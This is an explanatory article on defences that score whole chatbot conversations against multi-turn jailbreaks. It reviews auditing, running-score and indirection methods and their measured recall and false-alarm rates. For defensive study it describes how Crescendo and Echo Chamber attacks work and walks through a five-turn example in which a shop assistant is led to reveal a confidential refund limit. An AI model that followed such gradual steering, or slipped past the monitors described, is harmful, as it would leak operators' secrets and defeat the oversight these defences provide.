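# Defences that score whole conversations: context-aware auditing, accumulated-toxicity scoring and indirection detection

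## What are whole-conversation defences, and what problem are they meant to solve?

Whole-conversation defences are safety checks for chatbots that judge a conversation as it develops. They are meant to catch harmful requests that a user spreads over several messages. A company that runs a chatbot on a large language model (a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it) normally relies on the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and adds a separate check in case that training fails. Most of these checks look at one message at a time, so they can miss a forbidden request made through a series of messages, none of which looks alarming.

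A turn is one message from the user or one reply from the model. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety rules forbid, and a multi-turn attack is a jailbreak spread over several turns of a conversation. Such attacks still work on recent systems. Constantin (July 2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that researchers at Cisco had got past the safety filters of major chatbots within five turns, and that no model resisted completely.

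Three defence ideas have circulated together since June 2025. Context-aware auditing checks the conversation history for emerging risk. Accumulated-toxicity scoring combines the risk scores of single turns into one running score for the conversation. Indirection detection identifies messages that get their harmful meaning from earlier turns they refer to.

### How a single-prompt filter works, and how it fails

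Engineers call the check around a model a guardrail. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a review by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), describes it as a layer that inspects text entering or leaving the model and either allows or blocks it. If the guardrail blocks the text, the user gets a stock refusal instead of the model's answer. The decision often comes from a guard model, a separate model that labels messages or conversations as safe or unsafe.

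A single-prompt filter is a guardrail that receives only the latest message. With Microsoft's Prompt Shields, for example, a developer's software sends one piece of user text and any accompanying documents, and gets back a true-or-false answer on whether the text contains an attack. Wang and colleagues sorted about 45 guardrails by how much text they inspect, from single words to whole sessions, and most work on one prompt or one reply.

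A filter that scores only the last piece of a conversation can work well against a request that states its aim. But the model writes its reply from the whole conversation so far, so it can respond to meaning that depends on earlier turns, which the filter can't detect.

Microsoft described the problem in an April 2024 post on Crescendo, an attack named by its researchers that moves towards a forbidden result in small steps. Standard prompt filtering could not detect it, because no single prompt was a threat and the keywords revealed too little. The model was also unlikely to refuse, since each request asked for only a little more than it had just written. Russinovich and Salem (2025) measured the effect of context in *Crescendo*. A model complied with one request about a swear word 36.2% of the time when the request came on its own, and 99.99% of the time when one harmless question came first.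 In a separate test, they took a successful exchange and deleted the sentence that had pushed the model hardest towards the forbidden output, and the success rate stayed high. They concluded that the effect is cumulative, which makes it hard to stop the attack by blocking a single sentence.

### An example: the shop assistant and the refund limits

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service assistant. The assistant's hidden instructions, called the system prompt, include the shop's internal refund limits, such as the largest refund that staff may grant without asking a manager. The assistant must not reveal these limits, and it refuses customers who ask for them outright.

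Another customer gets the figure over five polite messages. The customer first asks how refunds work at this shop, then why some take longer than others, and then what a manager looks at when a refund needs approval. In the fourth message, the customer asks for a short list of what decides whether a refund goes through at once, and the assistant lists the size of the refund second. In the fifth, the customer only asks the assistant to expand on its second point, and the assistant gives the figure in its answer.

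The last message doesn't mention refunds, managers or limits. People send the same sentence every day about recipes and homework, so a filter that blocked it would be useless. An honest customer with a delayed refund might well send the four messages before it. Only the combination of messages gives the attempt away, and even that is weak evidence. A defence has to catch this customer without also catching the honest one.

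OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, part of a list of security risks for applications built on language models, describes a very similar case, in which a bank's chatbot has a system prompt containing a daily transaction limit of $5,000 and a total loan limit of $10,000. OWASP's main advice is to keep such data out of the system prompt and enforce the limits in ordinary software. A shop that followed this advice would have no secret for its assistant to leak, but the advice does not help when the model learned the forbidden material in training.

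Persistence of this kind can be effective. In *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) tried to extract confidential prompts from ten models. Their average success rate rose from 17.7% to 86.2% in a multi-turn setting that also exploited the models' tendency to please the user. Those models are now old, but the mechanism is general. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) similarly describes how repeated probes that build up context can succeed where a single question fails.

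### Where the three proposals come from

NeuralTrust's *Echo Chamber*, a company blog post of 23 June 2025, presented the three ideas together. It announced a multi-turn attack in which the user plants innocent-looking hints early on, then mostly refers back to what the model itself has said. This leads the model to supply the harmful content and then elaborate on it. The fifth turn of the refund example works the same way.

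The post makes three one-sentence recommendations near the end. "Context-Aware Safety Auditing" would scan the conversation history for patterns of emerging risk. "Toxicity Accumulation Scoring" would monitor several turns and detect when "benign prompts begin to construct harmful narratives". "Indirection Detection" would train safety layers to recognise prompts that implicitly use past context. The post gives no formula, training data or test for any of them.

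In the shop example, an auditor that sees all five turns might notice that every question relates to the approval rules. A running score would rise a little at turns three and four, perhaps enough to matter by turn five. An indirection detector would first work out what "your second point" refers to, then judge the request as if the customer had stated it explicitly.

The post says far more about the attack than about the defences. NeuralTrust gave success rates above 90% for sexism, violence, hate speech and pornography, about 80% for misinformation and self-harm, and above 40% for profanity and illegal activity. Most successful attempts took one to three turns. The exact percentages are hard to rely on because NeuralTrust's accounts are inconsistent, although the inconsistencies don't cast doubt on whether the attack works. The post's summary names five models, but its section on testing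 mentions two. The post also reports 200 attempts per model, but ten attempts for each combination of eight categories and two opening variants make 160. A press release from NeuralTrust (2025) three days later listed "illegal instructions" among the categories with success above 90%, but the post had put illegal activity in its lowest group.

NeuralTrust is also a vendor. SecurityWeek's *New AI Jailbreak Bypasses Guardrails With Ease* describes it as a firm founded in Barcelona in 2024 that protects its clients' language-model systems from this sort of abuse. In the press release, one of its founders called single-prompt analysis "obsolete", and the company presented its own products as able to detect and neutralise multi-turn jailbreaks. NeuralTrust may be right about the weakness, but it has an obvious commercial reason to describe the remedy with confidence.

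Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues published a fuller account, *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak*, in January 2026. They ran an automated version of the attack on 12 tasks against seven models from OpenAI and Google. It succeeded in 45.0% of cases, compared with 28.6% for Crescendo and 9.5% for an older single-message jailbreak. The tasks and procedure differ from those in the blog post, so the drop from 90% to 45% does not mean that models had improved. As defences, they recommend cleaning the training data, testing models with multi-turn attacks before release, and placing guardrails on inputs and outputs, though they concede that full coverage would take a lot of work. They did not test any of the three proposals from the company's post.

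The basic idea predates 2025. Microsoft's April 2024 post described a "multiturn prompt filter" that examined the prior conversation as well as the latest message. Microsoft said that feeding this longer text to existing detectors, unchanged, "significantly reduced" the effect of Crescendo, but it published no figures. Yet Russinovich and Salem, who both work at Microsoft, wrote in July 2025 that they knew of no defence against multi-turn jailbreaks apart from filters on the model's output.

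Researchers have since built many whole-conversation defences. *SpecGuard* (2026), which proposes monitoring conversations against written rules, lists several, including one that accumulates a learned safety estimate from turn to turn, one that combines the risk of the current turn with signals from the history, one that draws a graph of how intentions connect, and one that looks for the earliest turn at which the user has everything needed to do harm.

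### Four questions for a design

NeuralTrust's three sentences leave almost everything about a working detector unspecified. A developer would still have to decide what input the detector receives, what information it retains, how often it runs and what happens after it raises an alarm.

A detector can find only what is visible in the text it inspects. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, distinguish monitors that inspect one turn, one whole session, or several linked sessions, and argue that some attacks can be detected only with the wider views. The refund customer example needs at least whole-session monitoring. In practice, a single line of configuration can determine how much is checked. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, Amazon's guardrail checks all the messages in a conversation by default, but a developer can restrict it to the most recent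 one. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI applications, offers that restriction as a ready-made option, on the grounds that it can improve performance and cut costs in long conversations. In other cases the restriction seems unintentional. Drupal's bug report *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message* describes two plugins that receive the full chat history but check only the last message.

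Access to the history is also different from memory. A detector might reread the entire transcript at every turn and keep nothing in between. It might instead store a single number and update it, which takes much less computation but discards the wording, so the detector can't resolve a later reference to "your second point". *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) treats the defence as one score that changes during the conversation, and leaves open how much of the earlier text goes into it.

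Running a check before the model answers saves the computation of generating a reply that nobody will read. Running it afterwards lets the detector inspect the reply, which in the refund example is where the secret first appears, at turn five. Frequent checks use more computing time and also make a false alarm more likely. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent of one another, it will flag about 18% of harmless conversations that contain 20 user messages.

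Zhang and colleagues then end the conversation. One Amazon service leaves the response to the developer. Its check returns a number between 0 and 1, and the developer decides at what level to act and whether to block the message, let it through, try again or send it to a person for review (AWS, *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*). On 29 November 2026 Amazon previewed checks for the same service that take account of earlier turns (AiSeek, *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview*, 2026). The announcement included no performance figures.

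### How to measure a detector

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold, the score at which the detector raises an alarm. Four measures describe how well the detector works at that threshold. The counts below come from an invented example in which a service handles 10,000 conversations. Of these, 100 are attacks and the other 9,900 are benign traffic, meaning conversations from users who intend no harm.

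| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign conversations | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All conversations | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign conversations that it flags, 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are attacks, 80 out of 575, or about 14%, so about six in seven flags are false alarms. Precision is low because attacks are rare. If only 10 of the 10,000 conversations were attacks, the same detector would have a precision below 2%. Many papers report tests on a roughly even mix of attacks and benign conversations, which makes precision look far better than it would be in use.

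Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Researchers often compare detectors without fixing a threshold by reporting the AUC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random benign conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC covers every threshold, including many that no operator would tolerate, so a detector can have a high AUC and still catch few attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

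Zhang and colleagues avoided that problem by fixing the false-positive rate first. They combined human-written multi-turn attacks with real benign conversations, and set each existing classifier's threshold so that it halted 5% of the benign ones. They counted an attack as missed if the classifier let the model answer the first malicious message, which is a strict standard. The existing classifiers missed between 69.8% and 98.8% of the attacks, and the new method in *Conf-Guard* missed 61.6%. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model given a guard model's instructions, missed 26.7% but halted 14.0% of the benign conversations.

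Most of these classifiers were built to judge single turns, so the result is roughly what one would expect. The results for Llama Guard 3, which the researchers ran with and without the conversation history, are more surprising. It missed 76.7% of the human-written attacks with the history and 79.1% without it, so the history hardly helped. On a set of attacks generated by one of Google's Gemini models, adding the history raised the share it missed from 63.5% to 86.1%. Microsoft's report that a longer input was enough to help existing detectors evidently does not hold for all of them.

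## How does a model audit a whole transcript?

It is easy to pass a whole conversation to a guard model, but the results for Llama Guard 3 show that the extra text may not help. The history weakened detection even more when the model judged replies instead of prompts. In the *Conf-Guard* tests, with the false-positive rate again fixed at 5%, Zhang and colleagues found that 22.6% of the Gemini-written attacks got a harmful reply past Llama Guard 3 without the history and 60.6% with it. Besides the text, an auditor needs a way to work out how the turns relate to one another.

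### Joining the user's messages

*The Salami Slicing Threat* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes the simplest method, Cumulative Query Auditing, which needs no training. Each time the user sends a message, the software joins all of the user's messages so far into one text, without the replies, and asks a language model whether the combined text is harmful. If so, the chatbot refuses. Otherwise it answers the latest message. That model can be the same one that runs the chatbot, because a model trained to refuse harmful requests can already recognise many of them. Joining the messages counteracts the model's tendency to give most weight to the latest one.

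The paper includes a proof that this method stops gradual attacks, but the proof rests on a strong assumption. Let h(p | c) be the harm that a message p adds when the conversation so far is c. The assumption is that the harm added step by step roughly equals the harm of sending all the messages at once, with no conversation before them:

h(p₁ | nothing) + h(p₂ | c₁) + … + h(pₙ | cₙ₋₁) ≈ h(p₁p₂…pₙ | nothing)

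This assumption fails in the refund example. "Your second point" refers to a list in a reply, which the judge never receives. A judge might still flag the questions about approvals as suspicious, but it couldn't identify the last message as a request for the refund limit.

The researchers tested the method on the 100 forbidden requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set, with GPT-4o as both chatbot and judge. Auditing helped, but much less than the proof implies. It cut the success rate from 87% to 48% for the paper's own attack, from 64% to 38% for Crescendo, and from 54% to 19% for CIA, another multi-turn attack. For a version of the paper's attack that adapts to the model's replies, the rate fell only from 91% to 65%.

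The evidence on false alarms is limited. The researchers put 52 harmless requests through the same multi-turn procedure, and the chatbot refused none of them. A sample of 52 can't rule out a false-positive rate of 5%. The requests also came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, so few of them probably resemble an honest user's questions about a sensitive subject.

### Comparing the turns with each other

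Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), all at the security company Zscaler, trained a classifier specifically to read conversations. Their paper, *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, starts from the amount of computation needed to process a long text. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A mechanism called attention compares each token with every other token to work out which ones are relevant to it, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A conversation of 24 turns with 256 tokens each has 6,144 tokens, which means about 37.7 million comparisons in every layer of the network.

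The Zscaler detector avoids most of this work by splitting the job in two. An encoder processes each turn separately, producing a list of 768 numbers that summarises the turn and a similar list for every token. For 24 turns, this takes only about 1.6 million comparisons per layer. A smaller network then compares the summaries to detect patterns such as a return to a topic that the chatbot had refused to discuss. It can also use the lists for individual tokens when the exact wording matters. It outputs the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

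The team trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, about half of them attacks, and tested it on another 14,038, of which 5,856 were attacks. They report an F1 of 0.9394. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is 1 for a perfect detector and close to 0 if either is very poor. Recall was 92.1%, precision was 95.9% and the false-positive rate was 2.8%. Precision depends on how common attacks are, and they made up 42% of the test set. If they made up 1% of traffic, as in the invented example earlier, the detector's precision would fall to about 25%.

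The strongest competitor was Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's flagship Opus model, with a recall of 78.3% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%. The paper reports an F1 of 0.8691, but the stated recall and precision (90.6%) give 0.84, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 59.1% of the attacks and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, caught 66.1%, which suggests that general-purpose models are getting better at auditing without special training.

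The comparison favours the Zscaler detector, though. According to the paper, the team generated 3,211 of the 5,856 attacks (55%), and the training data covers the same kinds of attack. The team removed test conversations that shared an opening, an ending or their full text with a training conversation, but conversations from similar generators can still have a common style, which a trained classifier can learn to recognise. Claude had no such training, so a fairer test would use attacks from a source new to both systems.

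The team also removed parts of the detector to see what each contributed, a procedure called ablation.

| Version of the detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Compares the summaries but can't look back at tokens | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Looks back at tokens but can't compare the summaries | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Averages the summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |

Comparing the turns accounts for most of the attacks found, but on its own it nearly doubles the false alarms, because a harmless tutorial that gets steadily more detailed follows much the same pattern as an attack. Access to the wording helps the detector tell the two apart. Averaging has the lowest recall because it weights every turn equally, so harmless turns dilute the suspicious ones.

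The detector reads only the latest 24 turns and at most 256 tokens of each. In a 40-turn conversation, it never receives the first 16 turns, where an attacker might have prepared the attack. It also ignores the chatbot's latest reply. The reported figures come from complete conversations, so they don't show how early the detector would have caught an attack.

### Weighing two readings of the user's intent

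*TRACE*, by Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) at Texas A&M University and Amazon, builds the audit into the chatbot. The researchers trained the model to write a structured note before each reply, assessing the conversation's trajectory, meaning the sequence of turns and where it is heading.

The model first lists any signs of manipulation from a fixed set of 11. These include claims of authority, gradual narrowing from a broad topic to a harmful detail, and attempts to use an earlier refusal as leverage. It then makes the best case that the user is honest and the best case that the user is an attacker, and rates each from 1 to 10. Because the ratings are independent, an ambiguous conversation can score moderately on both. Finally, it gives the conversation an overall risk score from 1 to 5, which determines how it responds. At 1 or 2 it answers fully, at 3 it gives general information without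 details that would help an attacker, and at 4 or 5 it declines or offers a safer alternative.

The boundary between 3 and 4 depends on what a helpful answer would have to contain. In the refund example, a customer with a delayed refund and a customer trying to find the limit might both send the first three messages, and the honest reading would probably score higher. By the fifth message, the chatbot's own list shows that a helpful answer would reveal the limit, so the chatbot should decline even if the customer seems honest.

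The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, on 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 on sensitive but harmless subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the example notes. In a second stage, they ran the model on conversations and rewarded it for matching the correct risk score, finding the right signs of manipulation and acting consistently with its note. They penalised a score one level too low twice as heavily as a score one level too high. This second stage cut the average attack success rate from 29.0% to 14.5%.

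For the main test, the team ran seven automated attacks, each with 120 forbidden requests that the training had not covered. An attack succeeded on a request if any of its permitted attempts worked. They also measured how often each system fully answered harmless requests that look risky. The table gives averages.

| Defence on Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
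| None | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 with the full conversation | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| Instructions to review the full conversation | 44.0% | 61.1% |
| STAIR, which reasons about safety but had no multi-turn attacks in its training | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.3% |

When the same model was told to consider the whole conversation, attacks succeeded much less often, but the model also refused many harmless requests. *TRACE* avoided this trade-off. Llama Guard 3 still let through more than half of the attacks, even with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and instructions to consider where the conversation was heading. *Conf-Guard* used a version of Llama Guard 3 with only 1 billion parameters.

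*TRACE*'s advantage is smaller on unfamiliar attacks. Its training data included conversations from five of the seven attacks. The other two succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time against *TRACE*, compared with 24.2% and 20.0% against STAIR. With 120 requests, the difference between 19.2% and 20.0% is one request. Crescendo succeeded less often against STAIR (10.0%) than against *TRACE* (14.2%), although it was in *TRACE*'s training data.

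The good result on harmless requests is similarly limited, because both test sets consist of single prompts. They show that *TRACE* doesn't refuse a question just because it sounds alarming, but not how it treats a nurse or a security engineer who spends 20 messages on a dangerous subject for good reasons. In ordinary multi-turn conversations, *TRACE* almost never reported signs of manipulation. Under attack, it reported at least one sign at 4% of first user messages and 85% of seventh messages.

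Miah and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could target the note. An attacker who knew the list of 11 signs could write messages that avoid them, or try to influence what the model writes in the note. None of the seven attacks was designed to do this.

### Should an auditor read the replies?

Cumulative Query Auditing reads only what the user wrote, while the Zscaler detector and *TRACE* also read earlier replies. Kim (2026) argues in *Defensive M2S* for leaving replies out because they add a lot of text but comparatively little evidence. They are usually much longer than the user's messages, and the user is the one with the harmful aim.

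A user's messages taken together, even without the model's replies, can show more than the latest message alone. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) built a detector that converts text into a point in a mathematical space and checks whether the point is closer to known harmful or known harmless examples. They tested it on a collection of user messages without replies, and it classified more conversations correctly when given all the messages so far than when given only the latest one. This collection favours using all the messages, because its attackers use code words and spread their instructions over several turns.

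A transcript without the chatbot's replies doesn't show what "your second point" refers to, or whether the chatbot has already started to comply. It also doesn't distinguish a user who rephrases a question after three refusals from one who rephrases it after three misunderstandings. Kim concedes that the method may miss such signals.

Earlier replies fill these gaps and are available before the chatbot answers. Only the latest reply can show whether the chatbot revealed anything, but both the Zscaler detector and *TRACE* decide without it.

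A reply can also be hard to judge in isolation, for instance if the user has asked the chatbot to use harmless names for dangerous things. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found this weakness in a system that checked prompts and replies separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced it with a single classifier that reads each reply together with the conversation before it. Anthropic paid testers to look for jailbreaks that would work on most of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found 13 in about 695,000 attempts against the separate checks and 2 in about 226,000 against the single classifier. The rate roughly halved, but an estimate based on two cases is imprecise, and the two systems protected different Claude models.

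In the *Conf-Guard* results, Llama Guard 3 without the history missed far fewer of the Gemini-written attacks when it judged replies than when it judged prompts. This seems a more direct comparison, but the two tests count misses differently. The prompt test counts an attack as missed even if the chatbot refused, while the reply test counts only attacks that produced a harmful reply, so the reply figure would probably be lower even for an equally good detector.

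### What re-reading costs

If a conversation has n turns of L tokens each, an auditor that processes the full history at every turn reads L tokens at the first turn, 2L at the second and so on, for a total of L × n(n + 1)/2. For 40 turns of 300 tokens, that is 300 × 820, or 246,000 tokens. A detector that reads each turn only once processes 12,000. Doubling the conversation to 80 turns doubles the detector's total to 24,000 but almost quadruples the auditor's, to 972,000.

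A developer can reduce the total by running the auditor less often or giving it less to read. If the auditor runs only when the user sends a message, auditing the 40-turn conversation takes 120,000 tokens. If it also skips the replies, the total falls to 63,000, assuming that both sides write messages of equal length. The reduction is larger in practice because replies tend to be longer.

Another option is caching. A model that reads from left to right can store its intermediate results for text it has already processed, then process only the new tokens. The new tokens still have to attend to all the old ones, so a long history still adds computation. Cunningham and colleagues relied on caching to check replies while the chatbot was still writing them. Even so, their combined classifier needed about 50% more compute than the separate checks, partly because it used a larger model to examine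 replies.

They then added a lightweight classifier that screens all the traffic and sends only about 10% of it to the more accurate one. Together with newer models and other technical improvements, this cut the computation needed by a factor of 5.4. A further version uses probes, small classifiers that work directly on the numbers the chatbot computes while producing its reply, so the conversation doesn't have to be processed a second time. The final system uses less than a fortieth as much computation as the original combined classifier.

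*TRACE* also avoids a second reading, because the chatbot already has to process the conversation to answer. The extra work is writing the note, which averaged 251 tokens per reply in harmless conversations and 521 under attack. The user has to wait for it.

### Compressing the transcript

*Defensive M2S* ("multi-turn to single-turn") reduces computation by shortening the input. It discards the replies and arranges the user's messages as a bulleted list, a numbered list or text that looks like Python code. Kim trained existing guard models to classify conversations converted this way.

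The 779 training conversations, which averaged 10.6 user messages, reportedly took about 169,000 tokens in compressed form and 15.7 million with the standard method, a 93-fold reduction. But this comparison favours the compressed version. The standard method's total includes 7.3 million tokens for generating replies that a developer might already have, and it assumes training on every conversation as it stood after each user message. The compressed version uses each complete conversation only once. Training it on every stage as well would take roughly a million tokens, which would bring the reduction closer to 16-fold.

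On SafeDialBench, a collection of 2,037 multi-turn attacks, the input for one model, Qwen3Guard, shrank from 3,231 tokens per conversation to 173. The effect on recall varied widely between models.

| Guard model | Recall with the full conversation | Best recall with compression |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% (bulleted list) |
| Nemotron | 99.0% | 87.8% (numbered list) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.5% (numbered list) |

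The paper emphasises Qwen3Guard, the only one of the three that improved, but even this result is fragile. When Kim put the same messages in a numbered list instead of a bulleted one, Qwen3Guard's recall was only 33.6%, so the model must have been responding to something other than the messages' meaning. The full-conversation baseline is also odd, since it scored exactly 54.9% in all three training runs, while most of the other configurations varied by several points.

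The results on this benchmark also lack a false-positive rate. A guard model that flagged every conversation would have 100% recall, so neither Nemotron's 99.0% nor Qwen3Guard's 93.8% shows that the model can tell attacks from harmless conversations. Kim did measure false alarms in a smaller test of Llama Guard 3, with 102 attacks and 93 harmless conversations. With the bulleted list, it caught 98.0% of the attacks and flagged 1.1% of the harmless conversations. On SafeDialBench, the same model with the same kind of list caught 24.1%.

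## How are the scores of single turns added up?

In accumulated-toxicity scoring, a guard model scores each turn once, and simple software combines the new score with a number carried over from earlier turns. The model therefore doesn't have to re-read the whole conversation at every turn. A poorly chosen rule for combining the scores can make a detector flag long harmless conversations or miss slow attacks.

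### Five rules applied to the refund example

Suppose a guard model rates each message from 0 (harmless) to 1 (certainly harmful). It gives an ordinary message to the shop 0.10, and it gives the refund customer's five messages 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. These numbers are invented, and the last one is high, because a guard model that couldn't see the earlier turns would probably score a request to expand on "your second point" close to zero.

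The mean of the five scores is 0.20, the maximum is 0.30 and the plain sum is 1.00. A decaying sum keeps part of its old value, here 80%, before adding the new score s:

new total = 0.8 × old total + s

For the refund customer, it goes from 0.10 to 0.23, 0.38, 0.56 and finally 0.75. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", subtracts an allowance for what a normal turn scores, here 0.10, and never falls below zero:

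new total = max(0, old total + s − 0.10)

Its values are 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50. The table compares this customer with a harmless conversation of 40 ordinary messages and with a patient attacker who sends ten messages, none of which scores above 0.10.

| Rule | Refund customer (5 turns) | Harmless conversation (40 turns at 0.10) | Patient attacker (10 turns at 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
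| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Plain sum | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Decaying sum | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| CUSUM | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the shop sets each threshold at the refund customer's final score, so that every rule just catches this customer at turn five. The plain sum then flags the harmless conversation at turn ten because it is long. The decaying sum doesn't, because ordinary messages can never push it above 0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 0.50. But the margin is small. To catch the refund customer at turn three, the shop would have to lower the threshold to 0.38, which the harmless conversation exceeds at turn seven.

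Only the plain sum catches the patient attacker, but it also flags every harmless ten-turn conversation. The attacker's turns get the same scores as an honest customer's, so no rule that uses only these scores can tell the two apart. The guard model would have to score the turns differently.

Harmless turns also dilute the mean, as they did in the version of the Zscaler detector that averaged its summaries. If the refund customer sends 15 ordinary messages before the five questions, the mean falls from 0.20 to 0.125, while the maximum stays at 0.30 and CUSUM at 0.50. However, each message that scores below the allowance reduces the CUSUM total. Five messages with a score of 0 would bring it from 0.50 back to 0.

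The maximum score never falls as turns are added, but it is the same for a single message at 0.30 as for a steady climb to 0.30. An honest customer who phrases one question badly would trigger the alarm.

### Does a running total beat a single threshold?

The statistician Ewing Page published CUSUM in 1954 as a method for continuous inspection. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to conversations as part of a larger detector that also predicts how a conversation will develop. It first converts each risk score r into log-odds, ln(r/(1 − r)), and uses the average log-odds of benign conversations as the allowance. The conversion stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 counts for much more than a rise from 0.50 to 0.51.

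The stretched scale also gives more weight to very low scores. With an allowance equal to the log-odds of 0.10, the refund customer's five scores add up to 3.72. One further message scoring 0.01 would subtract 2.40, almost two thirds of the total. On the original scale, the same message would reduce CUSUM only from 0.50 to 0.41.

Yan and colleagues tested the detector on attacks from XGuard-Train, a large collection of multi-turn jailbreaks, and on harmless conversations about the same topics. It caught 88.7% of the attacks and flagged 7.9% of the harmless conversations. Without CUSUM, it caught 93.8% and flagged 13.8%, and it raised alarms an average of 1.49 turns before the model complied, compared with 1.11 with CUSUM. Adding CUSUM therefore reduced false alarms, but the detector missed more attacks. Raising the threshold on the detector without CUSUM might have had a similar effect, but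 Yan and colleagues didn't compare the two versions at the same false-positive rate.

*SafeDream* cites a proof that CUSUM gives the shortest detection delay for a given rate of false alarms. The proof applies to independent measurements whose behaviour before and after the change is known. Turns in a conversation depend on one another, and an attacker can choose how the scores change, so the proof gives little reason to expect the shortest delay here.

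Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, between a simple monitor and more complex ones called e-valuators. The simple monitor raises an alarm at the first turn whose score crosses a fixed threshold, which amounts to using the maximum score. The e-valuators learn how scores are distributed at each step and treat the sequence of scores as accumulating statistical evidence. Zhang and colleagues use the simple monitor's stopping rule in *Conf-Guard*.

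One of the e-valuators caught the most unsafe conversations in a dataset where people hired by Anthropic tried to make a model misbehave, but the fixed threshold raised its alarms earlier. Each monitor caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations. Schirmer and colleagues attribute this to the scores, which came from Llama Guard, a guard model that wasn't specially trained for the task. The monitors caught nearly everything in a different dataset, made up of single exchanges, where the scores came from a classifier trained for the task.

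Llama Guard received the conversation so far at every turn, so each of its scores could already reflect the history. This probably left less for a running total to add. Adding up scores can help more when each score covers only one message, but those scores are also worse.

### Peak-plus-accumulation scoring

Corll (2026) proposes a complete formula in *Peak + Accumulation* for use in a proxy, software that sits between an application and the language model. The proxy has to allow or block each request almost instantly. Calling a guard model would be too slow and expensive, so the proxy searches the user's messages for suspicious phrases.

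The phrases fall into categories with fixed weights. An attempt to give the chatbot a new role has a weight of 0.5, and an instruction planted for later use has 0.4. A claim that someone has authorised the request has 0.3, as does probing for a way round the rules. A turn's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, up to a limit of 1. Most ordinary messages match no category and score 0.

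Corll first considers a weighted average that gives later turns more weight, and shows why it can't exceed the highest turn score. If the weights w are positive and the highest score is m, then

(w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + … + wₙ) ≤ (w₁m + … + wₙm) ÷ (w₁ + … + wₙ) = m

If no single turn reaches the threshold, the average won't reach it either, however long the attack lasts. In the refund example, weights that rise evenly from 1 to 2 give an average of 0.217, hardly more than the plain mean.

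The average does respond to persistence. With four turns and the paper's weights, a conversation that scores 0.5 on every turn averages 0.5, while a clean conversation with a single suspicious turn averages at most 0.17. The paper's claim that the two get the same average is therefore too strong. An operator could use the average with a lower threshold, but the average of a series of moderate scores can't exceed the highest of them.

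Corll's formula starts from that highest score, the peak, and adds to it:

score = peak + 0.45 × match ratio + 0.15 × (number of categories − 1) + bonuses

The match ratio is the share of turns that match any category. The category term is zero if nothing matches, and the total can't exceed 1. Scores that rise over at least three turns in a row add 0.2 to the total, and a user who keeps sending nearly the same long message adds 0.7. The proxy blocks the request if the total is 0.7 or above.

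In one of the paper's examples, only the last of four messages matches a category, with a weight of 0.3. The score is 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.25, or about 0.41, and the proxy allows the request. In another, all four messages try to change the chatbot's role. The score is 0.5 + 0.45 × 1, or 0.95, and the proxy blocks the request. The weighted average would have been 0.5.

Ordinary messages can still dilute the score because the match ratio is an average. If six of them come before those four, the ratio falls to 0.4 and the score to 0.68, just below the threshold. In a two-message conversation, a single request for the chatbot to play a role brings the score to 0.725, and the proxy blocks a user who may only want help with a story. The repetition bonus could also block honest users, because four similar long messages in a row are enough to reach 0.7 without any suspicious phrases. People often resend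 a prompt with small changes when they don't like the answer.

### What the 90.8% recall measures

Corll tested the formula on 588 attacks and 10,066 benign conversations. It caught 534 of the attacks, a recall of 90.8%, and flagged 121 of the benign conversations, a false-positive rate of 1.20%. Precision was 81.5%, but it would be about 43% if only 1% of conversations were attacks. Most of the benign conversations were real ones from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, so the false-positive rate is more informative than one based on invented chats. But Corll included only WildChat conversations with at least three user messages, which left out the two-message conversations in which a single role-play request is enough for a block.

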